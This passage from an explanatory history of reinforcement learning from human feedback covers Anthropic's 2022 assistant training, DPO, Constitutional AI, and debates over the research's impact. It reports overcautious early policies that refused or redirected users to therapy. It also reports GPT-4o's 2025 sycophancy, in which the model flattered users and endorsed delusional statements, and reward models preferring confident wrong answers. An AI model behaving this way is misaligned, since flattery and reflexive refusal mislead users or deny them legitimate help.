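A month later, Anthropic published its own version. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants with up to 52 billion weights. Several people from the earlier OpenAI work, including Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell, worked on it.

Crowdworkers held open conversations with a model. At each turn they picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and picked the *more harmful* reply. They made about 118,000 comparisons of the first kind and 44,000 of the second.

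| | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reddit posts | Customers' requests, some by labelers | Crowdworkers' conversations |
| Policy first imitated | Reddit users' summaries | Labelers' demonstrations | A model prompted with sample dialogues |
| One question | Choose between two | Rank four to nine | Choose between two, every turn |
| Guidance for labelers | Detailed, with training | Detailed, with a screening test | Mostly their own intuition |

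Bai and colleagues chose workers by how well they wrote and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, researchers and workers agreed only 63% of the time. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, that is 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the labelers of 2020. Crowdworkers still preferred the assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advised treating this result with caution. Random disagreement apparently does limited damage if there are enough answers, but the judges in this test were also crowdworkers.

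The KL penalty became very small. Its weight was 0.001 and the policy typically drifted by less than 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A difference of 0.1 in reward moves a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary, although the 2019 policy trained without one had written gibberish.

The two goals conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of answer did much worse than chance on the other. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the way they had asked the questions. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores very well for harmlessness. Because workers always continued from the worse reply, the data never showed what a good reply to a persistent troublemaker looks like. The researchers had hoped the model would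 act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with a request and trying to talk the person out of it. They partly solved the problem by training on more requests for help, and advised others to ask workers to choose the better reply instead.

For about five weeks, they also had workers compare replies from newly trained policies, which they updated roughly once a week. To test whether this helped, they trained two policies on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. The first used only comparisons between replies from the original model. The second used equal parts from the original model, from replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and from the weekly policies. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. The 2019 summarization test was noisy and the tests with synthetic labels involved no people, so this is better evidence that human answers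 are more useful when they concern improved behaviour. However, the workers may have become better judges as the project went on, which would also have favoured the second policy.

### What developers train on now

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how training after the initial next-token stage has changed since then.

| Model | Date | Main stages after the initial training |
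|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Demonstrations, reward model from human comparisons, PPO |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Demonstrations, then repeated rounds with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds in which a reward model picks the best responses, followed by imitation and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Demonstrations, DPO, then rewards that a program can check |
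| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Large-scale training on checkable rewards, with imitation stages in between |
| MiMo Flash V2 | January 2026 | Several specialist models, combined into one |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that a response's reward is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. That term cancels when we put two rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula:

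$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\rho(y_1)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\rho(y_2)}\right)}}$$

Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ directly to make the recorded choices likely. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the first response and halved that of the second, the formula gives the first a two-thirds chance of being chosen. DPO still relies on people recognising what they can't specify, but it learns only from the pairs in the data because it has no separate reward model to score millions of new responses that nobody has judged. Llama 3's developers recovered some of that ability by using a reward model to pick responses and DPO to train on pairs.

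Another alternative is to have a language model compare the responses instead of a human labeler. Manning, which publishes a textbook on the method by Nathan Lambert, says that AI judgements cost a fraction of what human ones do, while human judgements are noisier but less biased. Noise tends to average out over many judgements, but the policy will learn a bias that runs through all of them.

Written principles can guide such a judge. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness, but had a model judge harmlessness using a short list of principles in ordinary English. This is compatible with the original claim that nobody can write down what people want, because that claim was about formulas. A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" works only because the model has already learned roughly what harm is from human writing. People now write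 the rules and the model applies them to individual cases, which Irving and Askell had wanted people to judge.

With checkable rewards, a program decides whether a response is right, for example by comparing it with the known answer to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. These tasks don't need human judgment, and Christiano and colleagues never claimed that tasks with an exact formula for the reward did. Models can improve a surprising amount by training on them. Still, tests may miss a bug, and they don't measure whether an explanation is clear or advice is kind. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

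For several models from 2026, developers first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics or coding. They then trained a single model to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token in text that the single model had written. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten specialists. Human comparisons could still influence the final model through a specialist, but their contribution is harder to trace.

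Leading developers don't publish enough to show how much they still rely on people's comparisons. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. He describes contracts in which a supplier delivers human comparisons in weekly batches, and says a smaller contract costs about $500,000. He also says that frontier laboratories treat their human preference data as a "competitive moat", even though academic studies find that AI-written preferences work about as well, and that reasoning models "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". Lambert is an informed observer who helped develop Tülu 3, but his account doesn't measure how much human data developers use.

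Lambert is clearer about demonstrations. AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones because, except on some of the hardest problems, strong models now write better examples than most people can produce in quantity. This is the situation anticipated in the original argument, where people can no longer usefully demonstrate a task but may still be able to judge a system's attempt at it.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

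On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval and says the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

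A thumbs-up from a ChatGPT user differs from the approval collected in the earlier experiments because the user may have a personal stake in the reply. InstructGPT's labelers had instructions and judged replies to strangers' requests. A ChatGPT user who has just described a quarrel with a sister is judging a reply about that quarrel, and probably likes to hear that the sister was wrong. The user is also reacting to only one message. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

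Signs of the problem had appeared in 2022. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. The reward model scored a polished, subtly wrong explanation of how Americans elect a president much higher than an honest "I don't know". The workers both wrote the requests and judged the replies. Lambert, inspired by OpenAI's John Schulman, lists as an open question whether different people should do the two jobs to avoid sycophancy.

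Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But users' approval was also part of the training reward, so this test had the same weakness as the training. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against this kind of overlap. The results of OpenAI's other tests generally looked good, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

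The episode is evidence against using raw approval from the person being flattered, and against using more of that approval to check the result. It is much weaker evidence against using comparisons by trained labelers. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, one of which involved the model's memory of past conversations. It also didn't say what made up its main reward signal, so the signal that had been limiting flattery may have included human comparisons. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight, test for sycophancy before release, and let testers' doubts block a release even when the numbers look good.

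### Did the research do more good than harm?

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 started an argument about the researchers, who had given safety as their reason for developing a method that now helped to sell a product. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in early 2023, Christiano defended the work he and his colleagues had done between 2017 and 2020.

His main argument is that someone had to build the basic solution before anyone could study the harder problems productively. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong once it worked. More ambitious proposals, such as debate and recursive reward modeling, also need a reward learned from an expensive judge. Researchers can also use a working system to see which predicted failures occur.

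One objection is that the method hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad but leaves bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without the method, and that if developers didn't use it, they would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes. He also thinks the method makes it easier to create and study realistic failures, for example by giving a model a judge who is easy to fool.

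The most debated objection is that if the method makes AI more useful, it brings in money and speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano wrote that the method was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitation worked nearly as well. He also thought holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt catch-up later.

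A commenter found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT, which they thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its training on human feedback. They credited ChatGPT with attracting about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He said that someone would have closed that gap soon anyway, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

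Their disagreement depends partly on how much better the method is than imitation, and the evidence is mixed. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with PPO and a reward model. He had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. But as others in the discussion noted, OpenAI seems to have trained the supervised model on the responses that human reviewers rated highest. If so, both models learned from human judgements, and the small difference suggests that PPO mattered little but is weaker evidence about whether the judgements mattered. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a model trained only on demonstrations is a cleaner comparison. It supports the critic, although a win rate doesn't show what customers would pay for.

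The critic also brought up Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Relying on guesses by the writer Gwern, the critic thought Microsoft had trained it without the method, and called the result "economically unviable". One participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other supervised models didn't. Another guessed that the method improves good responses only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. That would explain why the two sides disagreed about similar models, since a company may care most about the worst things its chatbot writes.

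The two sides disagreed less about investment than it had first seemed. The critic counted $10 billion out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion invested in AI in 2023. Christiano, who had assumed a narrower total, said he could probably agree to an increase of 2 to 5%. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, and worried more about having Microsoft and Google in the race. Nobody measured these effects, and the estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole rather than human feedback alone. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, while Christiano attributed much less to it.

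Both sides also had to guess what would have happened without the early work. Christiano was sure that someone would have developed the method once it became commercially important, and thought Schulman's team at OpenAI was likely to have done so. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with such a system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from the same group. If Christiano is right, the early work did less harm but also less good, because its main benefit would have been a head start on the harder problems.

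Christiano admitted that the head start had helped less than he expected. He had thought that debate, and methods that break a question into easier parts, would begin to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude", so the models had to be roughly a hundred times larger. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. The researchers could therefore have let others develop the basic method and spent those years on approaches suited to small models. Christiano called this the most compelling argument that the work hadn't had much impact. He thought the bigger argument that it had done harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models at all.
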